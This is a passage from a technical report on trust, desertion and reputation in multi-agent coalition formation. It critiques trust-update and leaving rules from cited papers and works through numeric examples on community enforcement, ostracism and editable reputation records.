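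Some models add a further penalty. Pant and Yu (2025), in *Trust Dynamics in Strategic Coopetition*, model organisations that cooperate and compete at the same time. With their typical settings and the strongest possible signals, the rule is:

- After good behaviour, trust T rises by 0.10 × (1 − T) × (1 − R).
- After a violation, trust falls by 0.30 × T × (1 + 0.5 × D).

D measures how much the agent depends on its partner, from 0 to 1. Pant and Yu call R "reputation damage", although it is the agent's own memory of violations. A violation raises R by 0.60 × (1 − R), and R then fades by 3% per round.

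Under this rule, the departure after 20 stays lowers A's trust in B from 0.94 to 0.66 if A does not depend on B at all, and to 0.52 if A depends on B fully. From 0.66, B needs 29 further stays to return to 0.94. Without the memory of damage it would need 17, and under fading memory with d = 0.9, which raises trust at the same speed, it would need 9.

In Pant and Yu's equation, 1 − R only slows the recovery of trust, although they describe it as a ceiling that keeps a damaged relationship from returning to its original state. R fades if there are no more violations, so trust can eventually climb to 1. In their simulations, the median recovery after 35 periods of cooperation was 111% of the earlier level.

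The extra weight on violations also makes trust too low in the long run. If we set aside R and D, a loss rate three times the gain rate makes A underestimate the odds of a partner staying by a factor of three. A partner that stays in 90% of rounds has odds of 9 to 1, but A treats them as 3 to 1 on average, so A's trust averages 0.75. For a partner that stays in 80% of rounds, A's trust averages 0.57.

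The evidence for the three-to-one ratio concerns how people and firms react to being let down. Pant and Yu's model matched the history of the Renault-Nissan alliance from 1999 to 2025 on 49 of 60 points. Their simulations also produced a median ratio of three to one, but largely because of the rates they put in. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a set of test environments for learning agents, uses the same ratio and cites studies of marriages, repeated games and product failures. In its example, trust takes 25 steps to build, and one defection erases it in 5. None of this shows that the lowered trust accurately predicts what the partner will do next.

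The additional penalty is a mistake if A needs a probability for an expected-utility calculation. The calculation already includes the harm from a departure, through the smaller payoffs A would get with one or two partners missing, so exaggerating the chance of departure would count part of that harm twice. A may also like B less for having left, as members do in the model of Boehmer and colleagues, but that change in preference belongs in the value A puts on B's company. A harsher rule might be useful as a deterrent, as long as A keeps the penalty separate from its forecast.

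### Who saw it, and why did it happen?

The same departure can affect observers very differently. Suppose D joined the coalition only three rounds before B left. Counting lowers D's trust in B from 0.80 to 0.67, but A's only from 0.95 to 0.91. Agents in other coalitions may not learn of the departure. If 20 agents form five coalitions of four, three see B leave and 16 do not. Vassileva and colleagues assume that everyone always knows who belongs to which coalition, so all the agents in their market could notice a departure, even though their trust rule ignores it. Where membership is private, outsiders depend on reports, which may be false.

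An agent with only a short record of another's behaviour can also be more cautious than counting suggests. For high-stakes decisions by language-model agents that share a memory, *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) replaces the success rate with the Wilson lower bound, a statistical estimate of how low the true rate could plausibly be. Applied to B, the bound would be 0.77 for A, which has seen 20 stays and one departure, and 0.30 for D, which has seen three stays and one departure. A newcomer with four stays out of four would get 0.51. These values are useful for deciding whether to admit an agent to a task where failure would be disastrous. Because they are deliberately low, they are not the probabilities A needs to calculate its expected utility.

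The same system keeps a separate record for each field of work, so an agent with a good record in coding still starts at a neutral 0.5 in medicine. Coalition members could likewise keep one record for departures and another for non-delivery, so that a single late delivery does not make a loyal partner seem likely to leave.

None of the three rules accounts for why an agent left, either. Falcone and Castelfranchi argue in *Trust Dynamics* (2004) that success doesn't always raise trust and failure doesn't always lower it. They say an agent must first interpret the outcome and decide what caused it, which it can't do if it represents trust only as a number.

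If A doesn't know whether B left by choice, it can average its trust in the two cases, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose A thinks there is a 60% chance that the new coalition's rules forced B to give up its old membership. If a forced exit is no evidence about B's future conduct, A's trust should be 0.6 × 0.955 + 0.4 × 0.913 = 0.938. Counting the event as 0.4 of a departure gives almost the same answer.

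But some forced exits are relevant to the forecast. If B left because it went bankrupt and may do so again, A has to include that risk, even though B wasn't disloyal. A can ignore an exit whose cause has disappeared, such as a law since repealed. If the other members expelled B for not delivering, A should count the exit as a failure to deliver. A also needs some evidence of the cause beyond B's word, since any deserter would like its departure to look forced.

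Staying needs interpretation too. If nobody made B an offer during the 20 rounds, its record shows little about how it would respond to one.

### Learning what kind of partner B is

Counting assumes at the start that every probability of staying is equally likely. An agent that knows more about the population can make a better estimate. Suppose half of all agents are steady and leave in 2% of rounds, while the other half are opportunists and leave in 30%. A's initial trust in B, a stranger, is then 0.84. If B leaves in the first round, the probability that B is steady falls from 0.50 to 0.06, and A's trust falls to 0.72. If B first leaves after 20 stays, A's trust falls only from 0.980 to 0.975, because A was already almost certain that B was steady. How far one departure should lower trust therefore depends on what kinds of agent B might be.

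*Sequentially optimal repeated coalition formation under uncertainty* (Chalkiadakis and Boutilier, 2010) developed this approach for agents that repeatedly form coalitions. Each agent has a hidden type, which in the paper's examples is its skill, not its loyalty. The other agents assign a probability to each possible type. In each round, the agents form coalitions, agree on a project and how to share the proceeds, and observe the result. Each agent then multiplies its old probability for each type by the probability of that result given the type, and rescales the products to add up to 1. It sees only its own coalition's results, so it learns nothing about agents in other coalitions.

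In one example, a skilled carpenter needs an electrician and can propose an ambitious project worth 1,000 or a moderate one worth 500. Failed projects earn nothing.

| Electrician's type | Carpenter's belief | Ambitious project succeeds | Moderate project succeeds | Belief after an ambitious project fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| Medium | 0.30 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.39 |
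| Bad | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.39 |

The ambitious project has an expected value of 540 and the moderate one 415, so the carpenter tries the ambitious one. When it fails, the carpenter's belief that the electrician is good drops from 0.50 to 0.22. The expected values are now 370 and 391, so with this partner the carpenter should switch to the moderate project. The carpenter's beliefs about a second electrician have not changed. That electrician seemed slightly worse at the start, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, but an ambitious project with them has an expected value of 430, so a single failure by the first electrician has made the second the better partner.

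The size of the revision depends on the task. If a moderate project had failed instead, the belief that the electrician is good would have dropped only to 0.29, because good electricians have a smaller advantage on easier work. A single trust score that falls by the same amount after every failure cannot reflect this difference. Keeping beliefs about types also lets an agent apply what it learns to new kinds of project. However, A needs to know how likely each type is to produce each result, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the size of the coalition. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier also assume that types never change, so their agents would be slow to notice a partner that has improved or become less loyal.

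### A second chance

Every rule so far needs new observations to correct a mistake, and distrust can prevent A from getting those observations. Suppose B stays in 90% of rounds but happens to leave in its first round with A. Counting lowers A's trust to 1/3. If A always finds somebody better after that, its trust in B will stay at 1/3. If A had overestimated B instead, it would have kept working with B and discovered the error.

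Psychologists call this the hot stove effect. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) shows that a bias towards low estimates appears even if a bad impression only makes an agent deal with the other less often, rather than stop altogether. The paper cites research that uses the effect to explain why people underestimate how trustworthy others are.

One remedy is for A to count the value of what it would learn from trying B. Suppose A is sure to earn 700 per round with its present partners. With B it would earn 1,000 if B is steady, which A considers 20% likely, and 500 otherwise. One round would reveal whether B is steady. A expects to earn 600 in that round, 100 less than usual. But there is a 20% chance that A will earn an extra 300 in every later round, worth 60 per round on average. The trial is therefore worthwhile if A expects at least two more rounds afterwards.

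Chalkiadakis and Boutilier's agents make this trade-off between earning and learning, but calculating it exactly is practical only for the smallest problems. Their most successful approximation scores a coalition by its expected payoff plus the gain A could expect, over just one round, from learning its partners' true types. In the example, B would score 600 + 60 = 660, so A would stick with its 700 even with a hundred rounds ahead. The approximation encourages some experiments, but it can still leave a distrusted agent out.

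Their simulations suggest that this happens often. Agents formed companies to bid for software projects over 500 rounds, knowing each other's roles but not their quality. In one version with ten agents, each agent initially gave any given partner's true type a probability of only 0.3. Agents using the approximation earned 76.9% of what fully informed agents earned. Yet at the end, only 8 of the agents' 90 beliefs about each other gave the true type a better than even chance. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier conclude that agents need to reduce only the uncertainty that matters for their own choices. This is good for the agents doing the learning, but it doesn't help a capable agent with a bad reputation if the others manage well enough without that agent.

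Another remedy is to let old evidence count for less over time. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a system that moves trust in an inactive agent halfway back to 0.5 every 30 days. Trust of 0.2 rises to 0.35 after one month and 0.43 after two. High trust also decays, from 0.91 to 0.71 in a month.

Waiting helps a deserter only if trust of 0.5 is enough to get a trial. If every coalition requires 0.6, an agent whose trust has faded back to 0.5 is shut out along with all newcomers. *Why Good Experience Can End Joint Activity* (Zhang, 2026) cites a 2024 model by Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo with the same difficulty. In that model, beliefs about an inactive seller drift towards a known average, and if buyers would not trade with an average seller, permanently displaying a bad record excludes the seller for good. Where a deserter can take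 a new identity, doing so also gives it everything that fading would, but sooner.

Zhang's own model concerns a similar trap with a different cause. One partner joins an activity partly as a favour to the other. Once experience suggests that it enjoys the activity for its own sake, it gets less credit for the favour. It may then start refusing to join, and once it does, no further evidence arrives. Zhang simulated 84 days in 36 environments consistent with couples' diaries. In each environment, at least 95.1% of the missed opportunities came from breaks that waiting could not end. More precise feedback from the activity could not help a pair that had already stopped. In the main environment, the partners lost 14.8% of their joint payoff when evidence came only from taking part, and 8.4% when the same expected amount of evidence came from outside the activity.

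A distrusted partner's record with other coalitions could serve as outside evidence. A can learn that B has since stayed in another coalition for 50 rounds without risking its own 1,000. But this works only if another coalition was willing to accept B.

B can also pay for the trial. Zhang's review mentions models in which good sellers trade at a loss to prove their quality, and workers accept negative wages so that employers can observe them. In the example above, B would have to offer A at least 100 to cover the expected loss in the trial round. The offer is some evidence of loyalty, because a steady B that expects to stay long can recover the money later, whereas an opportunist that plans to leave soon has less time to do so. In a hedonic game B cannot make such a payment, so B's return depends on A's curiosity, A's forgetfulness or a good word from someone else.

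## When does an agent leave for a better offer?

So far A has been judging whether its partners will stay, but A may also get an offer of its own. In an ordinary hedonic game, such as those in *Nash Welfare in Additively Separable Hedonic Games* (2026), an agent will move for any strict gain, so A would leave a coalition that gives it 1,000 for one that gives it 1,001. In the 2013 model by Ghaffarizadeh and Allan, where staying raises trust by 0.01 and leaving lowers it by 0.05, agents need a larger gain before they move. They weigh that gain against their attachment to their present partners and the reputation they would lose.

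### From proposal to departure

In this model, a coalition begins with a proposal. Suppose A invites B, C and D. In the agreement phase, each replies whether it is willing to join. In the commitment phase, the willing agents bind themselves and become members. Génin and Aknine proposed a forerunner of this procedure, a two-phase protocol without a central coordinator, in *Coalition Formation Strategies for Self-Interested Agents*. Their *Coalition Formation Strategies for Multiagent Hedonic Games* describes strategies for selecting and accepting proposals. Ghaffarizadeh and Allan extended these strategies.

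Members are free to leave, but the model restrains how often they do so with a minimum stay, a leaving fine paid to the remaining members, and an enrolment fee for joining another coalition.

Losing trust after a departure has little effect on the deserter, because agents don't consider trust when choosing whom to invite. A is as willing to invite B after B's tenth departure as before its first. A's distrust matters only once B is a member, when it lowers the value A places on the whole coalition. Suppose A trusts C and D at 0.9 but B at 0.3. The trust product is then 0.243, compared with 0.729 if A also trusted B at 0.9, and A becomes much more willing to accept an outside offer. If A leaves, C and D lose a partner because of B's record.

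### The rule for leaving

When an offer arrives, A leaves if

expected utility now × (1 + honesty) < expected utility of the offer × (1 − reputation coefficient).

Honesty is agent A's reluctance to leave its partners. The reputation coefficient is the share of an offer's value that A subtracts because leaving will damage its reputation. With honesty of 0.2 and a coefficient of 0.15, A leaves only if the offer is more than (1 + 0.2)/(1 − 0.15) ≈ 1.41 times as good as what it has.

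The two sides of the rule's inequality measure different things. A multiplies the value of its present coalition by the trust product but does not discount the offer, as if its new partners were certain to stay. The table shows the effect on a coalition with three partners that is worth 1,000 to A if they all stay.

| A's trust in each partner | What the present coalition counts for | A leaves for any offer above |
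|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 125 | 176 |
| 0.6 | 216 | 305 |
| 0.7 | 343 | 484 |
| 0.8 | 512 | 723 |
| 0.9 | 729 | 1,029 |
| 1.0 | 1,000 | 1,412 |

The intended margin of 41% applies only if A trusts its partners completely. Trust starts at 0.5, so A would leave a new coalition worth 1,000 for one worth 180. A would not turn down an offer no better than what it already had until trust reached 0.9, which would take 40 steps even if nobody ever left. Large coalitions are even more fragile. With ten partners trusted at 0.9, A would value a coalition worth 1,000 at only 349 and leave for any offer above 492.

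Moving doesn't solve the problem, because A discounts the new coalition as soon as it joins. Suppose A leaves its 1,000 for an offer of 200 from three agents it trusts at 0.5. Once A joins, the 200 counts for only 25, and A would leave again for an offer of 40. The minimum stay slows these moves to smaller payoffs but doesn't stop them, because a few steps of loyalty raise trust by only a few hundredths.

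### The trouble with percentages

Applying the same trust discount to both sides would remove the largest error, but the rule would still fail for coalitions that harm an agent. These are common in hedonic games because agents can dislike their companions. Suppose A's present coalition has an expected utility of −100 and the offer has one of −140. A should stay. But the rule multiplies −100 by 1.2 for honesty, giving −120, and −140 by 0.85 for reputation, giving −119, so A moves to the worse coalition. The honesty coefficient increases the harm counted for staying, while the reputation coefficient reduces the harm counted for leaving. If A's present coalition is worth 0, honesty has no effect, and A leaves for any positive offer.

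Positive payoffs cause a related problem, as a model of climate treaties shows. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four countries, three of which suffer from pollution. The fourth does not, but it has to cut its emissions as a member of the treaty. It gets 3.076 if all four countries cooperate and 4.5 if it leaves and the other three keep cooperating. The second payoff is 1.46 times the first, so the fourth country leaves under the 1.41 rule. Adding 10 to every payoff does not change its gain from leaving, which is still 1.424, but the ratio of 14.5 to 13.076 is only 1.11, so it stays.

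The rule also treats rich and poor agents differently for no good reason. Country 1, which gets 13.4 from the full treaty, would have to gain 5.5 before it left, while Country 4 would leave for a gain of 1.3.

Grabisch and colleagues avoid this by subtracting a fixed cost from the payoff of any country that leaves. They justify the cost by the harm to the remaining members, who have to run the treaty with fewer contributors, but it could also represent the leaving country's loss of reputation. Without the cost, the fourth country leaves the full treaty. One of the other three then gains 0.143 by leaving too, which leaves only a pair. Once the cost reaches 1.424, the fourth country no longer gains by leaving. The others would each lose 0.079 by leaving the full treaty even without a cost, so all four stay. Total emissions are then 11.25, compared with 14.4 when only a pair remains.

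A cost of leaving can keep members in a coalition, but it doesn't give outsiders a reason to join. In this example, the fourth country never gains by joining an existing coalition, so the full treaty can form only if that country signs first, which has a probability of 0.19.

### The first departure and the tenth

With a coefficient of 0.15, A deducts 30 when it leaves for an offer of 200 and 300 when it leaves for an offer of 2,000, even though it deserts the same people and everyone else hears the same news. In the simulated market of *Coopetition-Gym v1*, where every agent can see the others' reputations, the loss depends on the agent's expected future and not on the size of the offer. A defection there may be profitable in one transaction and still be a poor choice, because the agent bears the loss over all the later transactions it can expect.

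The coefficient is also the same for an agent's first departure and its tenth. Grosz, Kraus and colleagues (2002) show in *The Influence of Social Norms and Social Consciousness on Intention Reconciliation* how it could depend on the agent's record. They simulated teams whose members could drop an assigned task to do a better-paid job elsewhere. Such an agent faces the same choice between a commitment and an outside offer, although it drops a task rather than leaving the team.

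Under one of Grosz and colleagues' policies, each agent has a score that rises with every default and halves each week. As the score rises, the agent earns less from some of its tasks, following an S-shaped curve. By their formula, a rise from 0 to 1 costs the agent about 3% of the full pay for those tasks, a rise from 4 to 5 about 17%, and a rise from 9 to 10 about 3% again. Another default therefore costs an agent little if its score is very low or very high. Grosz and colleagues wanted the small penalty at low scores so as not to punish moderate defaulting too severely. The small penalty at high scores is a weakness if the aim is to restrain serial deserters, but it may well be realistic.

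### A corrected comparison

The rule below is this report's own proposal. It values both coalitions in the same way and subtracts each cost separately. A leaves if

V(offer) − V(now) > leaving fine + enrolment fee + R + H.

V is a coalition's expected utility under the subset formula. R, the reputation penalty, is what A loses later because others know it left. H is the amount A would give up to keep its word, which replaces honesty. All the terms are in the same units, so negative payoffs cause no problems and adding 10 to every payoff makes no difference.

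For R, the rule borrows from Glass and Grosz (2003), in *Socially Conscious Decision-Making*, whose agents add their income now to a discounted sum of their future income. Suppose leaving costs A an amount r in every later round, and each round counts for δ times as much as the one before. Then

R = r × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = r × δ/(1 − δ).

With δ = 0.9, R is nine times r.

Suppose each coalition carries out a single project, and A trusts its present partners at 0.9 each. The present coalition is then worth 880, as before. Three strangers now offer A a project worth 1,400, of which A would get 60% with one partner missing and 20% with two missing, the same proportions as at present. If A trusts the strangers at 0.5, the offer is worth

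0.125 × 1,400 + 0.375 × 840 + 0.375 × 280 + 0.125 × 0 = 595.

Agent A should stay, even without counting any cost of leaving. Under the original rule it would leave, because 1,400 × 0.85 is 1,190, which is more than 729 × 1.2, or about 875.

The decision is closer if the offer comes from three old acquaintances whom A also trusts at 0.9, because the offer is then worth 1,232, or 352 more than the present coalition. Suppose the leaving fine is 100, the enrolment fee is 50, and a damaged reputation would cost A 20 per round, which makes R 180. Leaving then costs A 330 in total, for a net gain of 22. A leaves unless keeping its word is worth more to it than that.

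The answer changes with A's circumstances, as it should, whereas a coefficient of 0.15 has the same effect in every round. If A has already deserted several coalitions, and one more departure would cost it 40 per round, R rises to 360 and A stays. If only five more rounds will follow, R falls to 74 and A leaves with 128 to spare. Glass and Grosz observed the second effect in their simulations. When agents knew that their team would break up after 52 weeks, defaults rose steeply over the last ten weeks. In the final week, they were nearly three times as frequent as in teams with no known end.

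The corrected rule needs more information than the original. A has to estimate how far to trust agents it may never have met, as well as r, which depends on how others will react when they hear that A has left. In the model by Ghaffarizadeh and Allan, the true value of r must be close to zero, because nobody refuses to invite a deserter. The agents still discount every offer by 15% to allow for a loss that others rarely impose. The loss occurs only when a deserter later shares a coalition with an agent it once abandoned, because that agent now trusts it less and will leave a little sooner.

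### What the simulations tested

Ghaffarizadeh and Allan simulated 20 agents with four mixes of attitudes to risk, running each simulation for 100 steps and repeating it 20 times. A risk-neutral agent considers only expected utility, a risk-averse agent gives up some expected utility for safety, and a risk-seeking agent gives up some for the chance of a large gain. Among risk-seeking and risk-neutral agents, utility was highest when honesty was between 0.15 and 0.20. Coalitions lasted 8 steps with risk-seeking agents, 12 with risk-averse ones and 17 with risk-neutral ones, so more caution did not always make coalitions last longer.

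All three lifetimes are short compared with the 40 steps it takes for trust to rise from 0.5 to 0.9. Trust between partners who began as strangers would be 0.58 after 8 steps and 0.67 after 17. A would leave a coalition worth 1,000 for any offer above 275 at step 8, or above 425 at step 17. The one-sided discount alone would make coalitions break up early, whatever the agents' attitude to risk.

It may also explain why some honesty helped. Honesty raises the value an agent puts on its present coalition, which cancels part of the discount. With three partners trusted at 0.9 and a coefficient of 0.15, honesty of 0.17 is just enough to make A refuse an offer no better than what it has. The agents may have done better because they made fewer pointless moves. If so, a rule that discounted both the present coalition and the offer would need less honesty or none.

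There is other evidence that moderate attachment to one's partners increases income, though the effect depends heavily on the setting. Glass and Grosz gave their agents a conscience: each agent awarded itself "brownie points" for keeping a commitment and deducted them for breaking one. They varied the weight of these points in the agents' decisions from 0 to 1. As the weight rose, agents defaulted less and earned more from team tasks. Total income, which includes outside jobs, peaked at a weight of about 0.3, because agents with a stronger conscience turned down outside jobs that were worth more than the harm to the team.

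That peak appeared only in the busiest teams tested. In teams with fewer tasks, total income seemed to be highest when agents gave conscience no weight, and it varied little over a wide range of other weights.

Their conscience also differs from honesty in that it depends on the agent's past. Oddly, the more loyal an agent has been, the less its conscience troubles it when it defaults. Suppose an agent drops a task worth 50 for a job worth 145. By their formula it loses 17 points, whereas it would have gained 3 by refusing. If it started with 100 points, defaulting leaves it with 20% fewer points than refusing would have. If a long record of loyalty had brought it 1,000 points, the difference is 2%.

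Grosz and colleagues varied two weights, one for conscience and one for future income, in teams of 60 agents. Under a policy that cut the pay of unreliable agents, individuals earned most with δ = 0.85 and no conscience. Under a second policy, which gave the most valuable tasks to the agents with the best records, they earned most with δ = 0.4 and a conscience weight of 0.1. These values of δ give next week's income a weight of 5.7 under the first policy and 0.67 under the second. The best settings differed this much between two ways of punishing the same defaults, so there is little reason to expect honesty of 0.15 to 0.20 to be best outside the model that produced it.

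A level of conscience that suits the whole population may not suit each member. When Grosz and colleagues mixed agents with and without a conscience, those without one earned slightly more than their teammates. Yet teams in which nobody had a conscience earned less per agent than teams in which everyone did. This happened because an agent that defaulted kept all the pay from the outside job, while the whole team split the cost of the missing work. Grosz and colleagues concluded that such a small advantage would give designers little incentive to build less responsible agents.

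None of these results shows that the reputation coefficient deters anyone. Ghaffarizadeh and Allan never varied it, so they had no runs without it for comparison. In their leaving rule, honesty and the coefficient matter only through the ratio (1 + honesty)/(1 − coefficient). If both start at 0.15, raising honesty to 0.20 has the same effect on who leaves as raising the coefficient to about 0.185. The simulations therefore tested how large a margin agents should demand before leaving, but they can't distinguish a margin due to loyalty from one due to fear of a damaged reputation.

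*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) has a more suitable design. Its baseline is a simulated market in which agents can only talk to each other, and it adds one mechanism at a time. With the reputation mechanism, each agent has a public score that starts at 1 and follows the fading-memory rule with d = 0.9, so a first defection lowers it to 0.9. Agents in the baseline can still complain about each other in public, so the comparison isolates the effect of an official record rather than reputation in general.

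A test of deterrence would have to let agents use their trust in others when choosing whom to invite, then measure whether agents that desert end up with worse partners than those that stay. Running the 2013 model with and without its coefficient would not be enough, since the rule itself makes agents that discount every offer by 15% move less often than agents that discount nothing.

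## Why would a bad reputation cost a deserter anything?

In Ghaffarizadeh and Allan's model, the reputation penalty is a fixed coefficient in the leaving rule. A penalty can also arise from other agents' choices, but only if they see the departure or hear about it, trust the deserter less as a result, expect less from a coalition that includes the deserter, and therefore make it fewer or worse offers.

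Suppose B has left and now wants to rejoin A, C and D. With B back, the coalition is worth 522 + 398t to A, where t is A's trust in B. Under fixed steps, B's departure lowered that trust from 0.70 to 0.65. Agent E, who has the same abilities as B and whom A trusts at 0.70, also wants to join. A expects 801 with E and 781 with B, so even without any desire for revenge, it chooses E unless B makes up the difference of 20 per round.

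Without E, A would take B back, because it can expect 781 with B and 522 with only C and D. Even at a trust of 0.3, A could expect 641 with B. The penalty for desertion therefore depends on competition for places, and an agent that nobody can replace loses little by deserting its partners.

### How large the loss must be

Suppose B can make a one-time gain g by leaving, such as a signing bonus, but will then earn L less in every later round. Valued like the penalty R in the corrected leaving rule, with weight δ on the next round, the total loss is

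δL/(1 − δ).

B is better off staying if g < δL/(1 − δ). *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) gives the same condition for repeated games in which any defection ends cooperation. If everybody observes everything, the condition is no harder to meet in a larger group.

With δ = 0.9, B's future losses, weighted by δ, add up to nine times the loss per round, so a loss of 20 per round deters any one-time gain below 180. With δ = 0.5, they add up to only one round's loss. The weight δ also has to include the chance that B will take part in the next round. If B values the next round at 0.95 of this one and has a 90% chance of taking part in it, δ is 0.855 and the future losses add up to about six times the loss per round.

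Many departures bring a lasting gain instead. If the new coalition gives B an extra h in every round, starting now, the gain is worth h/(1 − δ), or 10h when δ = 0.9. A loss of 20 per round, starting next round, is still worth 180, so B leaves for anything above an extra 18 per round. Reputation is therefore better at preventing desertion for a one-time gain than at keeping agents in second-best coalitions. That may be desirable, since a lasting gain often means B's abilities are more useful elsewhere.

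Slow or incomplete news weakens the deterrent. If the loss begins five rounds later, it shrinks from 180 to 106. If B meets future partners at random from a pool of 19, and only the three it deserted know what happened, its expected loss is about 28.

### How strangers find out

The three agents that B deserted already know what it did, so they need no reports. The difficulty is with the strangers B hopes to join next, and economists have studied it as "community enforcement". Most of their models use the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Defecting here means failing to deliver, and agents must change partners every round.

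Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, proved that such a community can sustain cooperation because a defection against one agent brings sanctions from others. In one of his examples, agents know only their own experience. Jindani (2019), in *Community enforcement using modal actions*, explains that in this case each agent cooperates until a partner defects against it, and from then on defects against everybody. Defection spreads until it reaches the agent that started it. This threat is strong, but a single mistake ruins cooperation for the whole population.

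Kandori's other solution gives each agent a public label, such as a reputation or a licence. In Jindani's account, the label shows how many more rounds of sanctions the agent should face from others. Anyone who fails to carry out a sanction is labelled for sanctions too. Mistakes do no lasting harm because the sanctions expire, but somebody has to keep the labels accurate.

Later work suggests that large groups need shared information of this kind to cooperate. In *Communication and Community Enforcement*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) assume that each agent has a small chance of being a "bad type" that never cooperates. Agents recognise each other, but any two of them rarely meet. Under these assumptions, cooperation is impossible without communication. In a group of 1,000 agents with δ = 0.99, A meets B about once in 1,000 rounds, so B gives almost no weight today to a loss at their next meeting.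 A remembers accurately what B did, but can act on that memory too late to deter B.

Cooperation becomes possible again if partners can talk before they act. When each agent passes on everything it has heard, one victim's news reaches nearly all 1,000 agents in a dozen or so rounds. A loss that begins then still counts for almost 90% of what it would if it began immediately. A community can also divide into smaller groups whose members meet more often, but Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) point out in *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* that the members then give up some gains from trade with outsiders.

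### Why others would refuse a deserter

An agent that hears of a defection must also have a reason to act on it. Under Kandori's contagion strategy, a patient agent that has just suffered a defection may prefer to keep cooperating, because defecting in turn would spread defection and spoil its own future partnerships. Later versions of the strategy avoid this problem by making the collapse of cooperation temporary.

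Greif (1993), in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, describes a setting in which refusing to hire a cheat serves a merchant's own interests. The Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants in the eleventh-century Mediterranean, relied on agents in distant ports. An agent in Palermo could sell a merchant's goods, report a lower price and keep the difference. According to Greif, the merchants formed a coalition that hired only its own members and never again hired anyone who had cheated one of them.

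In Greif's model, as summarised in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2008), an honest agent costs less to hire than a known cheat. Suppose an agent could steal 90. Under the deterrence condition with δ = 0.9, it stays honest only if it would lose at least 10 per round by stealing. An agent with a clean record would lose, say, 6 per round in work for other merchants, so its employer needs to pay it only 4 more than it could earn elsewhere. A known cheat has already lost that work, so an employer would have to pay it 10 more. Each merchant avoids cheats to save money, and these separate decisions produce the group's sanction.

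Historians disagree about whether this coalition existed. Edwards and Ogilvie argue that none of Greif's examples shows that it did. They cite letters in which the traders used Jewish and Muslim courts, and disputes in which the authorities sent soldiers to make a debtor pay. A reply, *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008), uses documents and quantitative evidence to argue that the law played only a marginal role in problems between merchants and agents. The dispute doesn't affect the model's logic, but it means the Maghribis are not secure evidence that reputation works without support from courts.

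Refusing to work with a deserter can look like desertion. Suppose A leaves a coalition because D, which has abandoned several others, has just joined it. If each departure lowers trust by a fixed step, A loses as much trust as if it had left for money. In Greif's account, the Maghribis had a rule for such cases, under which an agent who cheated a known cheat kept his good reputation.

Jindani's solution is to have each agent deal with at least three partners at a time, and to compare its actions with what most others did in the same round. Refusing an agent whom everyone else refused is not unusual, but an agent stands out if it refuses one everyone else accepted or accepts one everyone else refused. In an example with the prisoner's dilemma, agents need to look back only one round. The method tolerates occasional wrong moves and a few agents that act at random. It fails if the only errors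 are in observation, because agents then blame every unusual action on misperception and sanction nobody.

### Why victims may keep quiet

Reports help only if the agents that know the truth are willing to tell it. *Ostracism and Forgiveness* (Ali and Miller, 2016) shows that a victim may prefer to hide a partner's defection. In its example, Ann, Bob and Carol form three pairs that meet at random times. At each meeting, each partner chooses an effort level a, which lowers its own payoff by a² and raises the other's by a + a². If both choose the same a, each gains a, whereas an agent that makes no effort while its partner chooses a gains a + a².

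Suppose all future meetings with one partner are together worth as much as one meeting today.

- If only Bob punishes Ann for shirking on him, she compares a + a² with a + a, so he can expect an effort of at most 1.
- If Carol automatically learns of it and punishes Ann too, Ann compares a + a² with a + 2a, and effort can rise to 2.
- If Carol learns of it only from Bob, Ann may meet Carol first and shirk on her as well. Effort can then be at most 1.25, even if Bob always tells the truth.

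But Bob has little reason to tell the truth. If he reports Ann and he and Carol shun her forever, the two of them have only each other and can sustain an effort of 1. This is worth 1 to him today and 1 later, 2 in total. If he says nothing, Carol still makes an effort of 1.25, and he can shirk on her and gain 1.25 + 1.56 = 2.81. He therefore keeps quiet, Ann can predict this, and effort falls back to 1. Ali and Miller prove in general that permanent ostracism works no better than leaving each pair to itself.

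If Ann will eventually be forgiven, Bob can look forward to working with her, and cheating Carol would delay this by making him an outcast too. When agents are patient enough or the society is large enough, temporary ostracism sustains more cooperation than permanent ostracism. Trust that recovers after a departure may therefore deter more than trust that never does, because victims are more willing to report. This argument applies mainly to non-delivery, since A, C and D could hardly hide B's departure.

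Ali and Miller (2022) find in *Communication and Cooperation in Markets* that if both sides are tempted to cheat, honest reporting survives only at low volumes of trade. This limit disappears if only one side is tempted, so they recommend arranging trade to remove the temptation for the other, for example by having one side move first.

### False and edited records

Fear of retaliation also distorts reports. Wolitzky describes Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels's study of eBay data from 2006 and 2007, when buyers and sellers rated each other. Sellers often posted their rating soon after the buyer's, especially when both ratings were negative. A buyer who expected this had a reason not to complain, and in 2008 eBay stopped sellers from rating buyers. Some sellers pay buyers not to complain. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) mention a seller who, after a mix-up,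 sent a buyer more than the purchase price and asked him not to leave a negative comment.

In *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, Pei (2025) studies agents who can edit their own records, for example by persuading customers to delete bad reviews or write good ones. He proves that agents almost never cooperate if they can erase entries and live long enough.

An agent that can erase the latest entry in its record can always show its next partner the same record it has today, so defecting never worsens its prospects. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile only if it improves them. Suppose each act of cooperation lowers the agent's payoff by 10, and the best possible record is worth 1,000 more than an empty one. The agent then can't profitably cooperate more than about 100 times, however long it lives, which is a negligible share of the rounds in a long life.

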